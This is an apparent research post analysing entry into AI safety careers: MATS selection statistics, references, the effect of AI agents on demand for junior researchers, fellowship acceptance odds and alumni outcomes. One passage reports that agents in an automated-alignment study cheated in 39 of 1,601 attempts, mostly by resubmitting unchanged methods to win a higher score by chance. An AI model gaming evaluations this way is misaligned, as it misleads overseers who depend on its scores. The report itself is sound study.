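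MATS has some data on references, but only for fellowships. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors' teams ranked 19.6% of cohort 10.0 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of those who didn't. This was the largest difference for any type of referee. The comparison is partly misleading because the 7.2% group includes people who dropped out or were rejected before giving any references. A fairer comparison is with applicants who had a referee in academic AI or machine learning, of whom 11.3% were ranked. Among finalists on the empirical track, having an AI safety referee predicted ranking with an AUC of only 0.57.

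Such references were a weaker guide to how fellows did. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows in cohort 9.0. The 32 with an AI safety referee had an average mentor rating of 7.65, against 7.31 for the rest. Adding this information to reviewers' scores did not improve predictions, probably because reviewers had already picked up the same qualities from the rest of the application. Fellows with a referee in academic AI or machine learning averaged 7.18, against 7.67 for those without one. With so few fellows, either difference could be due to chance.

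None of this tests what employers say they value, because MATS recorded where referees worked but not what they wrote. A lukewarm letter from an AI safety researcher counted the same as an enthusiastic one. General research doesn't settle the matter either. An older summary of hiring studies reported a correlation of 0.49 for peer ratings, higher than for any method in the table above, but Sackett and colleagues set that figure aside because many of the underlying studies had compared peer ratings with supervisors' opinions of a person's character, such as how hardworking they were, instead of with their job performance.

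Personal knowledge can overrule a poor application. Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor who runs his own selection process, had 23 trainees who also went through the regular one for cohort 10.0. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that nine passed the scoring stage and 14 failed. Mentors' teams ranked five of the nine and eight of the 14, almost the same proportion. The eight may have reached that stage through Nanda's own process. He may have seen abilities that the scoring missed, or favoured people he already knew. Ratings at the end of the programme would help to show which.

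Relying on colleagues' opinions shuts out people who have never worked with anyone in the field. These include students at universities without AI safety researchers, people who live far from research hubs, and career changers whose referees are managers in other industries. Only 4.4% of cohort 10.0 applicants who had a referee from an industry outside AI were ranked. Many may have been weaker applicants for other reasons, but an excellent reference from a bank or hospital probably means little to a mentor who doesn't know the person who wrote it.

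A junior can get a useful reference by doing a fellowship, but fellowships prefer applicants who already have a reference. MATS has described its system as a "chain of trust", in which advisers select mentors and mentors select fellows. This lets MATS support research that its own staff aren't qualified to judge. However, applicants whom nobody in the chain has met must convince a stranger through a written application, which the evidence above suggests is a poor way to judge them.

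Outsiders still have a chance, however. Only 250 of the 2,203 applicants to cohort 10.0 had a referee at an AI safety organisation, and about three-quarters of the 189 who were ranked had none. Permanent jobs may be harder for outsiders to get than fellowships, because hiring mistakes are more serious.

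## Is AI reducing the demand for junior researchers?

AI agents, which can write code and run experiments with little human input, may be taking some of the work that junior researchers do. In interviews that MATS Research held in late 2025, organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Teams at some frontier labs said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and they were moving towards agents that build entire features.

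The interviewees also thought senior engineers benefited far more from these tools than junior engineers did. An experienced engineer notices when an agent's code is badly designed and tells the agent what to fix. Junior engineers often accept the code as it is, and somebody has to rewrite it later.

### Replacing juniors and helping seniors

The argument combines the claim that agents can do tasks juniors used to do with the claim that seniors gain more from agents than juniors do. Either could be true without the other. Employers would still have a use for juniors if agents ran all the routine experiments but juniors could direct them as well as seniors can. Juniors would become less attractive even if agents replaced nobody, as long as they helped seniors more, because seniors would give up more research for each hour they spent supervising.

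The earlier example of a junior who produces 0.5 units of work and takes up a fifth of a supervisor's time shows how. The supervisor would otherwise produce 2 units, so supervision reduces their output by 0.4 and the organisation gains 0.1 overall. Suppose agents raise the supervisor's output by 50%, to 3, and the junior's by 10%, to 0.55. Supervision now reduces the supervisor's output by 0.6, so the organisation loses 0.05 by hiring the junior, even though the junior is more productive than before. If agents had raised both outputs by 50%, the organisation would have gained 0.15. With these numbers, if the supervisor's output grows by 50%, the junior remains worth hiring in the first year only if their own output grows by more than 20%.

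AI can take over tasks without replacing the people who do them. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) divides the effect on juniors into three parts. AI takes over some junior tasks, and it lets a firm do the remaining ones with less labour. Both usually reduce the demand for juniors. But AI may make juniors good enough to take on work that seniors used to do, which increases the demand for them. The net effect depends heavily on how much senior work juniors can take over.

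### Young workers in the wider economy

Employers outside AI safety have been using these tools for several years, so their hiring offers a partial test. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses US records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over.

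Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as elsewhere (89 instead of 110 for every 100 employed at the start). The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

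The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to AI. In occupations where people mainly use AI to help with their own work, young people's employment was flat or rising, and workers over 40 did slightly better than elsewhere. This fits both halves of the employers' argument.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors don't claim that AI caused the gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations. The gap is 18 percentage points, but it falls to 9 after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. It is unclear which figure better reflects AI's effect. Graduates may have struggled for other reasons, such as disrupted education during the pandemic, but AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

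From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large national survey, and the survey gap could be chance. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

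The age range also matters for AI safety because the median MATS fellow is 27. Among people aged 26 to 30, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was about 5 points in the main sample, which could be due to chance, and 7 points in a second sample, which probably was not. Fellows may therefore be old enough to avoid the worst of what is happening to 22-year-olds.

Hosseini and Lichtinger compared firms instead of occupations. They searched nearly 200 million job advertisements and counted a firm as an adopter if it had tried to hire someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 of about 281,000 firms counted as adopters. They used LinkedIn profiles to count the junior and senior people each firm employed.

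Junior employment at firms that adopted AI and at other firms moved in parallel until the end of 2022. Over the next six quarters, junior employment at adopters fell by about 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment continued on its earlier path. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firms gave roughly the same figure, so shocks that affect everyone at a firm equally can't explain the fall. As in the payroll data, the fall came mainly from slower hiring.

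After 2023, tasks that AI can do became rarer in adopters' junior advertisements, but senior tasks didn't become measurably more common there. Juniors at these firms seem to have lost some of their old work without taking on much of their seniors' work.

The fall in junior hiring began soon after ChatGPT's release, which is surprising because new technology usually takes years to change employment. Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon, but the researchers couldn't test this. If those firms overestimated AI, junior hiring could recover.

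### The case against remote work

Remote work is the main rival explanation. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) points out that the occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. Rankings of occupations by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77, so a researcher who measures only AI exposure may mistake the effect of remote work for an effect of AI.

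Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, AI exposure and remote-work exposure predicted almost the same fall in the junior share of new hires, about 5 percentage points by 2025 for a large difference in exposure (two standard deviations). When they put both into one model, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Hiring also shifted towards experienced people in firms and regions that had actually offered more remote work in 2021 and 2022.

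Their explanation is close to the supervision argument that AI safety employers make. In their model, each junior takes up a fraction of a senior's time, and remote work raises that fraction and slows learning. They cite research in which engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18.3% more feedback. A firm could therefore want fewer juniors because its staff work remotely, even if it never used AI.

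The timing gives the remote-work explanation some support. According to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the junior share of hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) describes a separate study by the economist Joshua Mask, which found lower earnings for new workers in occupations exposed to remote work and no consistent harm to those in occupations exposed to AI.

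Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied by applying Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data as closely as they could. AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. In their own comparison of occupations, accounting for remote work narrowed the gap only from 18 points to 15. The two teams may disagree because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and classified people by job seniority, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payrolls and classified people by age.

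Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison of firms doesn't settle the dispute. Earlier research suggests firms that went remote were more likely to adopt generative AI later, so adopters may have cut junior hiring partly because remote work had made juniors harder to supervise. Lambert and Schindler say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on work, and their data end in 2025.

Employment of young Americans in AI-exposed occupations has clearly weakened at the firms in the payroll data, but it is unclear how much of this is due to AI. The implications for AI safety are even less clear, because the payroll sample includes few firms with fewer than ten employees, the size of many safety nonprofits. AI safety is also growing quickly, so it could add junior jobs even while the average firm cuts them.

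### When novices gain the most

In some experiments, however, AI helped less experienced workers most. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support agents whose software suggested replies in customer chats. Novices gained the most, and the most experienced staff gained little. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite several other experiments in which AI helped less experienced or less skilled people most with a given task.

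Customer support suits novices because the same problems recur. A model trained on thousands of earlier conversations can show somebody in their first week how the best staff handle a forgotten password. The novice also finds out within minutes whether the answer worked.

A safety researcher often has neither advantage, because few people may have run a similar experiment and a bug can produce a result that looks like a discovery. AI helps a junior who can't tell the difference produce results faster, but a supervisor then has to check them. Routine parts of research, such as plotting data or setting up a standard training run, are more like customer support, so a junior might gain as much from AI on those tasks as the novices did.

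Even if AI makes beginners more productive, employers won't necessarily hire more of them. If an AI assistant lets two beginners do the work of three, an employer with a fixed amount of work needs one fewer. AI safety organisations with long backlogs of experiments are less likely to run out of work, but a shortage of supervisors could still limit how many beginners they hire.

### Agents doing safety research

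*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its Fellows programme, is a more direct test. It had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They did a small version of what an iterator does on a fellowship: they read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained the model for about half an hour, and used the score to decide what to try next.

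The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. For example, a method that raised a model from 60% to 80% on a safety test closed half the gap to 100%. The agents worked on three to five tests at once, and a method scored zero unless it improved results on all of them without clearly damaging the model's general abilities. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

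For comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. All had written a relevant paper and worked in AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average), so many were probably near the boundary between juniors and experienced hires. They had up to eight hours for each idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours.

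The humans had only one attempt at each idea, while the agents could learn from their failures. The agents also tried about 150 methods per problem, compared with about four human ideas. If a typical human idea were as good as a typical agent's method, the agents would still have the best one on all seven problems about 80% of the time, just from having more attempts. This estimate treats every attempt as independent, although the agents built on each other's work. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and note that researchers at frontier labs might have produced better ideas.

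The advantage that iterators offer is volume, which still matters. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help, since scores were similar across 30 runs with one and 30 without. So agents can do much more than routine execution on problems with good tests, and the threat extends to people with a few years of experience.

In another early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the ten behaviours that the agents were trying to fix, so it doesn't show that the model was nearly as safe overall.

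Before the agents started, humans had chosen the problems, picked and checked the tests, and written rules against cheating. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Deciding what to measure and noticing when a good score is meaningless both draw on research taste, which employers already find hard to hire for.

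Many safety problems have no reliable test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that on such problems, even agents that are trying to help may produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither humans nor other agents notice. If this is right, safety organisations will need more people who can check research, and juniors who accept an agent's output uncritically won't meet that need.

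The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. Suppose a task once took six hours to write and four to review. If writing becomes ten times as fast, the task takes 4.6 hours, and review makes up 87% of that time. Adding agents would then help little without more reviewers. An employer could respond by training juniors to review, or by hiring only people who already know how.

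### A junior with agents

Agents could also make it easier for juniors to prove themselves. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would lower the minimum technical skill needed to contribute. Some companies had begun allowing AI in their coding interviews, and Neel Nanda let applicants use it in a ten-hour research task. A student who would once have needed a year to learn enough programming for a first project might now finish one in a few weeks.

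Chen and colleagues' study is an encouraging example. Its first author, who was in the Anthropic Fellows programme, worked with two co-authors and many AI agents to produce research on ten separate problems. However, the first author may have already had years of experience, and few juniors have access to that much computing power.

Finished projects will also become weaker evidence that an applicant is ready to work with little supervision if agents make them easy for everyone. Suppose 30% of applicants are ready, and 60% of them can finish a good-looking project, compared with 10% of the others. An applicant with a finished project then has a 72% chance of being ready. If agents raise the completion rates to 95% and 70%, that chance falls to 37%. Applicants would then do better to explain which of the agent's results they rejected and why.

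AI agents could reduce or increase the supervision a junior needs. An agent can explain unfamiliar code and find simple bugs, so the junior interrupts their supervisor less often. If this halved the supervision time needed by the junior in the earlier example, hiring them would be worthwhile even after the supervisor's output had risen to 3 and the junior's to only 0.55. But a junior who submits five times as much code, much of it poor, could need more of the supervisor's time than before. The hiring managers and research leads MATS interviewed described juniors producing code that needed rewriting, but MATS didn't measure how often this happened or whether training reduced it.

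### How firm is the forecast?

The interviewees reported the difference between senior and junior engineers from experience, but the fall in demand for juniors was a prediction. Most of the technical organisations also expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, while Kidd expected amplifiers to be the most sought-after within a year or two. Juniors rarely have the experience for either role, but in January 2026 Kidd still described iterators as the people everyone mainly wanted to hire.

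The newer report's author told a reader who asked that MATS hadn't formally checked how well the predictions in its 2024 report had held up. His impression was that they had been right about the general direction.

Hiring figures can't yet confirm the forecast for AI safety. The June 2026 count included about four early-career vacancies, but it covered a single day, so it can't show whether the number has fallen. Anthropic asked for the same experience in its alignment job advertisement that month as in the earlier version.

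The forecast could also affect hiring before anyone knows whether it is correct. Like short AI timelines, it gives employers a reason not to train juniors whose work would take years to justify the effort. If AI safety employers behave as Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect ordinary firms did, they will cut junior hiring before agents can do the work.

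## What does the gap do to juniors' careers?

Most people who apply for an AI safety fellowship don't get one. MATS received 2,203 applications for cohort 10.0 and made 126 offers (5.7%).

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | – |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached the last stage | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
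| Got a work test, an interview or a ranking | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Got a ranking from at least one mentor's team | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

A language model screened the applications and graded the ones that passed. Mentors' teams reviewed only the people who reached the last stage, so no prospective mentor considered the other 1,399 applicants. Offers went to 6.4% of people who chose the empirical track, 5.2% for theory, 3.8% for policy and strategy and 2.2% for compute infrastructure. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some of the people counted under one track got in through another.

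MATS has become harder to get into. Applications have grown about fivefold since winter 2023-24, while places have only doubled. That winter, MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants. Acceptance rates for individual mentors ranged from 2.6% to 33%, so an applicant's odds also depended on which mentors they chose.

Other programmes are even harder to get into. Pivotal, a London fellowship, estimates in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* that it accepts 3.5% of applicants. According to Zurek's research, many fellowships accept fewer than 3%.

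### What repeated applications achieve

If every application has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one offer from *n* applications is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 5.7%, three applications give a 16% chance and twelve give about 51%. When *p* is 3%, the chances are 9% and 31%.

These figures are too optimistic for most people, because applicants differ and are judged on the same qualities each time. MATS divided the empirical-track applicants into fifths by application score and reported how many in each fifth were ranked by a mentor's team. The other columns below are estimates, which assume that 73% of ranked applicants in every fifth received an offer (the track average) and that nobody's chances change between applications.

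| Fifth of applicants, by score | Ranked | Estimated chance of an offer | After three tries | After twelve tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.9% | 0.7% | 2% | 8% |
| Second | 2.7% | 2.0% | 6% | 21% |
| Middle | 3.0% | 2.2% | 6% | 23% |
| Fourth | 8.4% | 6.1% | 17% | 53% |
| Highest | 28.7% | 20.9% | 50% | 94% |

On these figures, someone in the middle of the pool has about a one in four chance of getting an offer within twelve applications, while someone in the top fifth is almost certain to get one. Across the whole pool, about 40% would get an offer, compared with 55% if everyone had the average 6.4% chance per application.

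The chance of getting a ranking also varies widely within the top fifth. MATS's text gives a chance of 60–70% for people in the top tenth, which is slightly too high to be possible. Only about 97 people in the top fifth got a ranking, so even if all of them were in the top tenth, only 58% of the top tenth would have got one.

Each rejection should therefore lower an applicant's estimate of their chances. Someone who knows nothing about their own score should put their chance at 6.4% before any rejections, 4.8% after three and 2.6% after twelve. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* reports that many organisations send the same letter to people who nearly got in and people who never had a chance, which makes it harder for applicants to judge their chances.

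The table exaggerates how fixed an applicant's chances are. MATS used the score to decide who reached the last stage, so low scorers had little chance of doing well, but another programme might have scored them differently. Zurek points out in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that even similar programmes such as MATS and Astra may want different people. Applicants also improve, and selectors make mistakes. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is by an applicant who had no machine-learning experience on their résumé and still got a place with OpenAI's safety team. *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships* is by an undergraduate who had done some research on robustness and security but had no offers.

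### People who apply again

Returning applicants to MATS did better than newcomers, whereas they would have done worse if rejection only revealed weakness. According to MATS, mentors' teams ranked 15.2% of the 567 returning applicants to cohort 10.0, compared with 6.2% of the 1,633 first-time applicants.

| | Returning applicants | First-timers |
|---|---|---|
| Average application score (out of 4) | 1.93 | 1.51 |
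| Reached the last stage on the empirical track | 49% | 31% |
| Of those, ranked by a mentor's team | 25.9% | 14.6% |
| Average score of those at the last stage | 2.51 | 2.44 |

Returning applicants to MATS were 1.6 times as likely to reach the last stage of the empirical track and, once there, 1.8 times as likely to get a ranking. The first ratio is rough because it includes people who never chose that track. These figures don't support MATS's conclusion that most of the advantage comes from the early stages. At the last stage the two groups had almost the same average score, so mentors' teams must have liked something about returning applicants that the score didn't measure.

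Returning applicants may have become better researchers, met some of the mentors, or learned what a good application looks like. Many of the weakest applicants also probably gave up after one attempt and so never counted as returning. Some returning applicants had been fellows before. A commenter on Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had already done MATS. That would be about a dozen people in a cohort of 120, and they presumably had far better odds than someone returning after a rejection.

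MATS asked only whether people had applied before, not when they had applied or how far they got, so its data can't show how much a rejected applicant gains from a second attempt. 481 returning applicants got no ranking, which for most of them meant at least a second failure.

### The cost of applying

An application to MATS can take from a few hours to most of a working week. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reported that one took 22 hours and didn't lead to an offer: four hours for the general form, 13 for questions for individual mentors, two for the coding test and three for a work test. Twelve applications of that length would take 264 hours, or more than six full-time weeks, though yeedrag found that polished answers could be reused elsewhere.

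Pivotal's staff suggest treating an application as a bet. Their examples fit this formula:

expected gain = *p* × (stipend + other benefits − income given up) + value of feedback − cost of applying

In one example, an undergraduate has a 2% chance of getting a place and would give up £3,000 of part-time earnings for a £7,500 stipend. They value the other benefits, such as contacts and a start in the field, at £8,000. Applying takes £80 worth of their time, and Pivotal allows £10 for what they learn from it, so the expected gain is £180. An early-career professional with a 10% chance would give up £16,000 for the same stipend and values the other benefits at £10,000. Applying takes £180 worth of their time, so even with the same £10 for learning, they expect to lose £20.

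The numbers are fictional, and the results depend mostly on the guess about other benefits. Without it, the undergraduate's gain shrinks to £20, and the professional would be £8,500 worse off even if Pivotal accepted them. Still, the examples show why a low acceptance rate deters experienced people more than students.

A commenter who had lost motivation replied that the calculation leaves out much of the burden of applying. Someone who is already applying as much as they can has to skip one application to make time for another, rather than give up an evening's leisure. Programmes with thousands of applicants rarely give feedback, and a long run of rejections is discouraging.

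Research on science grants suggests that discouragement can affect a whole career. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared Dutch researchers who narrowly won an early-career grant with others who narrowly missed it. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much research funding, partly because those who missed the first grant applied for fewer later ones. This resembles the tournament Hepburn described, in which the person in 53rd place starts the next round further behind.

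A narrow failure doesn't always do lasting harm. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compares American scientists who narrowly won a major grant with those who narrowly missed one. Those who missed were more likely to drop out of the funding system, but those who stayed later produced more highly cited papers than the narrow winners. These scientists already had research careers. A student with no job in the field has less to fall back on and may find it easier to leave.

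### What happens to people who get in

Former MATS fellows seem to do well. MATS reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10% co-founded active organisations in the field. More than 200 have worked at employers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute.

Some people work on AI safety without having a job in it. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, including 29% who were doing independent research. The other 49% had jobs or internships, or were doing alignment research in another setting such as a PhD. Slightly more than half of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer.

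Only 72 former fellows answered, 46% of those MATS contacted, and 78% of respondents worked on alignment. The share among everyone contacted would be 36% if none of the others worked on alignment and 90% if all of them did. People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true share is probably below 78%. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to work on alignment, it would be 57%.

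Clay's count has a similar weakness. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* gives a preliminary estimate that about 80% of former fellows from nine programmes are still in AI safety. Clay classified people using AI tools and his own judgement, and calls the result directional. He estimates that he found LinkedIn profiles for a third to a half of all former fellows. A commenter noted that he had profiles for 218 of the 446 alumni MATS claimed, and suspected that people who had left the field were less likely to list the fellowship.

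MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and received 123 replies. MATS reports that 50% to more than 80% of respondents in each cohort worked at an AI safety organisation, but its table gives 83% to 100%. The table also lists every respondent from two cohorts as working at a frontier lab, which is hard to believe. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound, and these contradictions are another reason not to rely on its employment figures. Respondents most often credited MATS with better skills (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional contacts (24) and a mentor's reference (21).

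Results from MATS may not apply to less prestigious fellowships, because its name helps more on a CV and its fellows were probably stronger candidates to begin with. Zurek expects lower retention from short or remote programmes. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, collected claims from 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). LASR Labs, which runs a research fellowship, says 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, a policy fellowship, reports 70% (58 of 83 people). BlueDot Impact says 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term. The programmes admit different people and count different outcomes, so these figures can't be used to rank them.

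### Would they have got there anyway?

None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Suppose 80% of a programme's fellows end up in AI safety, but so do 60% of the applicants who narrowly missed a place. The fellowship would then have changed the path of about 20% of fellows. Some fellows would probably have worked on AI safety anyway, since almost a quarter of MATS's winter 2023-24 fellows expected to do independent alignment research that winter if MATS hadn't existed.

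Comparing applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it would work well because luck plays a large part in which side they fall on. Thomas-Walters cites one senior researcher who rated 60 junior safety researchers early on and again with hindsight. The ratings hardly changed on average, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale. The researcher had initially rated one of the two strongest performers below average.

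Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into the field faster, so it wouldn't be a failure if they would have arrived eventually anyway. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months. These figures are alumni's own guesses, which a study could test by measuring how long alumni and a comparison group took to find their first safety job.

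Even a good comparison of applicants would leave out the people whom fellows beat to a job. Thomas-Walters argues that a placement makes the field larger only if nobody equally good would otherwise have filled the post. For junior posts, someone equally good may often be available. If three organisations each have one junior vacancy, a better fellowship can change who gets the jobs but not how many there are.

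### How long the first job takes

Little evidence is available on how long fellows take to find a job, and it is two years old. MATS followed up with 36 fellows who had done a four-month extension after the winter 2023-24 program, and 18 replied in December 2024. Those 18 had started MATS almost a year earlier and finished the extension about five months earlier.

Of the 18, six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes and three had no paid work. One was building skills in industry and another had co-founded Decode Research, a safety organisation. MATS reports the share who had joined established organisations as 6% in one place and about 17% in another. The second figure is probably closer, because it would mean three people, which brings the total to 18. Although 61% described themselves as working full-time on AI safety, few of them had anything like a permanent job.

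Most of the MATS fellows surveyed had hoped to join a frontier lab. MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to do so and succeeded, although one person joined a lab in a technical job outside safety. Mentors had judged that 41% of the 56 fellows they assessed from the same cohort could get an offer from a lab's safety team within a year. The mentors may have been generous, or the fellows may have been good enough but the labs didn't have jobs for them. At the end of the extension, most respondents worried about whether they were ready for technical roles, and they mentioned top labs asking for three to five years of engineering experience.

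A fellowship run by an employer may lead to a job more directly. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial guide, reports that over 40% of Anthropic's first cohort joined the company full-time. If that is right, it fits the finding that employers trust people they have already worked with. Anthropic reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from the programme.

Another fellowship is an obvious next step for fellows who finish without a job. One MATS fellow wondered whether repeating MATS was their best realistic option. Clay found that 11.1% of fellows had gone on to another fellowship, but the eventual share will be higher because he included people who were still on their first. A commenter compared taking several fellowships to a student doing several internships. That is reasonable if each one teaches something new, but less so if someone repeats a fellowship because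 nobody will employ them. Clay's data don't distinguish the two cases.

### Ways to gain experience

Juniors who can't get a job yet have four main ways to become experienced hires. The comparison below is rough and partly a matter of judgement.

| Route | Time | Supervision | Pay | How people may leave AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD | Three to six years | A professor, who may work on other topics | Modest stipend | Drifting towards the professor's field |
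| Industry engineering | Several years | Managers and senior engineers | Usually the highest | Staying in a comfortable career |
| Independent research | As long as grants or savings last | Little, unless the researcher arranges it | Irregular | Running out of money or morale |
| Another fellowship | Three months to a year or so | A mentor in the field | Stipend | Failing to get the next place |

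A PhD offers the most stable research position. In the extension survey, academia seemed easier to enter than established safety organisations, and two people had entered or continued a PhD as their first choice. A PhD doesn't have to delay safety research. One former MATS fellow was turning an idea from the programme into a PhD project at Imperial College London. It also isn't always a commitment of several years, as another former fellow was pausing a PhD to join Anthropic. A PhD works less well under a supervisor with no interest in AI safety, because the student may gain research skill without getting to know the field or anyone in it.

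Industry work is the most direct way to meet the engineering requirements in job advertisements. One MATS alumnus thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old machine-learning job, where the technical problems were harder. Savings from a few years in industry can also pay for a later move into safety, though that move may never happen. Only 1.4% of respondents to the 2024 survey worked on making AI more capable, but they had all already got into MATS, so the survey can't show how many engineers postpone the move indefinitely.

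Although independent research lets a junior start immediately, it helps least with what employers find hardest to judge. A good paper shows that someone can finish a project. But without a supervisor, nobody can tell an employer how they work with others or respond to criticism. Alumni also found independent research hard to sustain. One called it "incredibly grueling and lonesome", and another, who had been applying for years to posts that fitted their circumstances, found short-term grants too stressful. In winter 2023-24, funding was the only obstacle that MATS fellows rated as larger at the end of the programme than at the start.

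Another fellowship provides the supervision and reference that independent research lacks, and it can give people time to publish. At the end of the main winter programme, over 60% of fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle. About 57% of those who stayed for the extension had published a peer-reviewed paper by its end or soon after. Pay varies widely. The unofficial guide to Anthropic's programme lists a stipend of $3,850 a week, or nearly $17,000 a month, about three and a half times what MATS fellows received in winter 2023-24. But each fellowship is short, and fellows have to compete again for the next one.

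A job in industry looks best for a junior who mainly lacks engineering skill. A fellowship or PhD makes more sense for one who already programs well but has never finished a research project. Independent research suits people who have savings and someone experienced willing to read their work.

### Start now or train first?

These routes take time, and some people think there isn't much left. *Stop applying and get to work* is by someone who began moving into AI safety full-time in March 2025 and spent about seven months mainly applying for jobs and fellowships. They came to think that applying rewarded looking competent over being competent, and started offering help to existing projects instead. The piece recommends that people with short timelines and enough savings choose a risk they want to reduce, find useful work that isn't being done, and start doing it.

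They also argue that this is a better way to get hired, since an organisation would often prefer someone whose work it has already seen. Their example is a volunteer for the website AISafety.info who later joined Redwood Research. One case doesn't show how often volunteering leads to a job, but the argument fits what employers told MATS about trusting people they know.

Several readers objected that few people can afford to work for nothing, especially those with children or student debt. One advised saving enough to last at least six months longer than planned, and having an ordinary job first to learn basic professional habits. Another warned that people who do lobbying or policy work without the right knowledge and contacts can do harm. A reader who had applied to many programmes found that the work tests made them a better writer and helped them decide what they wanted to do.

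Only quite short timelines rule out training before starting work. Suppose someone could contribute 0.4 units of useful work a year starting now, or train for two years and then contribute 1 unit a year. Training first produces more in total if the work will matter for more than three years and four months from now. For someone choosing in January 2026, if the work mattered until 2033, Kidd's central estimate for AGI, starting immediately would produce about 2.8 units and training first about 5.

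Training is usually the better choice under uncertainty too, because it gains much more if the future is long than it loses if the future is short. If the work is equally likely to matter for two years or eight, starting now produces 2 units on average and training produces 3. Starting now comes out slightly ahead only when the chance of the two-year future reaches about 80%.

This simple comparison undervalues starting now, because people also learn by working. If a junior would improve as fast at work as in training, starting now is the better choice. How fast they improve at work depends mainly on whether anyone will supervise them. The comparison may also overvalue training if AI agents take over the skills a junior spends two years learning. A junior could reduce both risks by looking for training that includes real safety work, or by keeping a job and spending a few hours a week on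 a small project.

### The lasting cost of a late start

Economists have studied delayed starts by following people who graduated in recessions. *The Long-Term Labor Market Consequences of Graduating from College in a Bad Economy* (Lisa Kahn, 2010) tracks white American men who finished college between 1979 and 1989. For each extra percentage point of unemployment when they graduated, they earned about 6–7% less at first and still earned about 2.5% less 15 years later.

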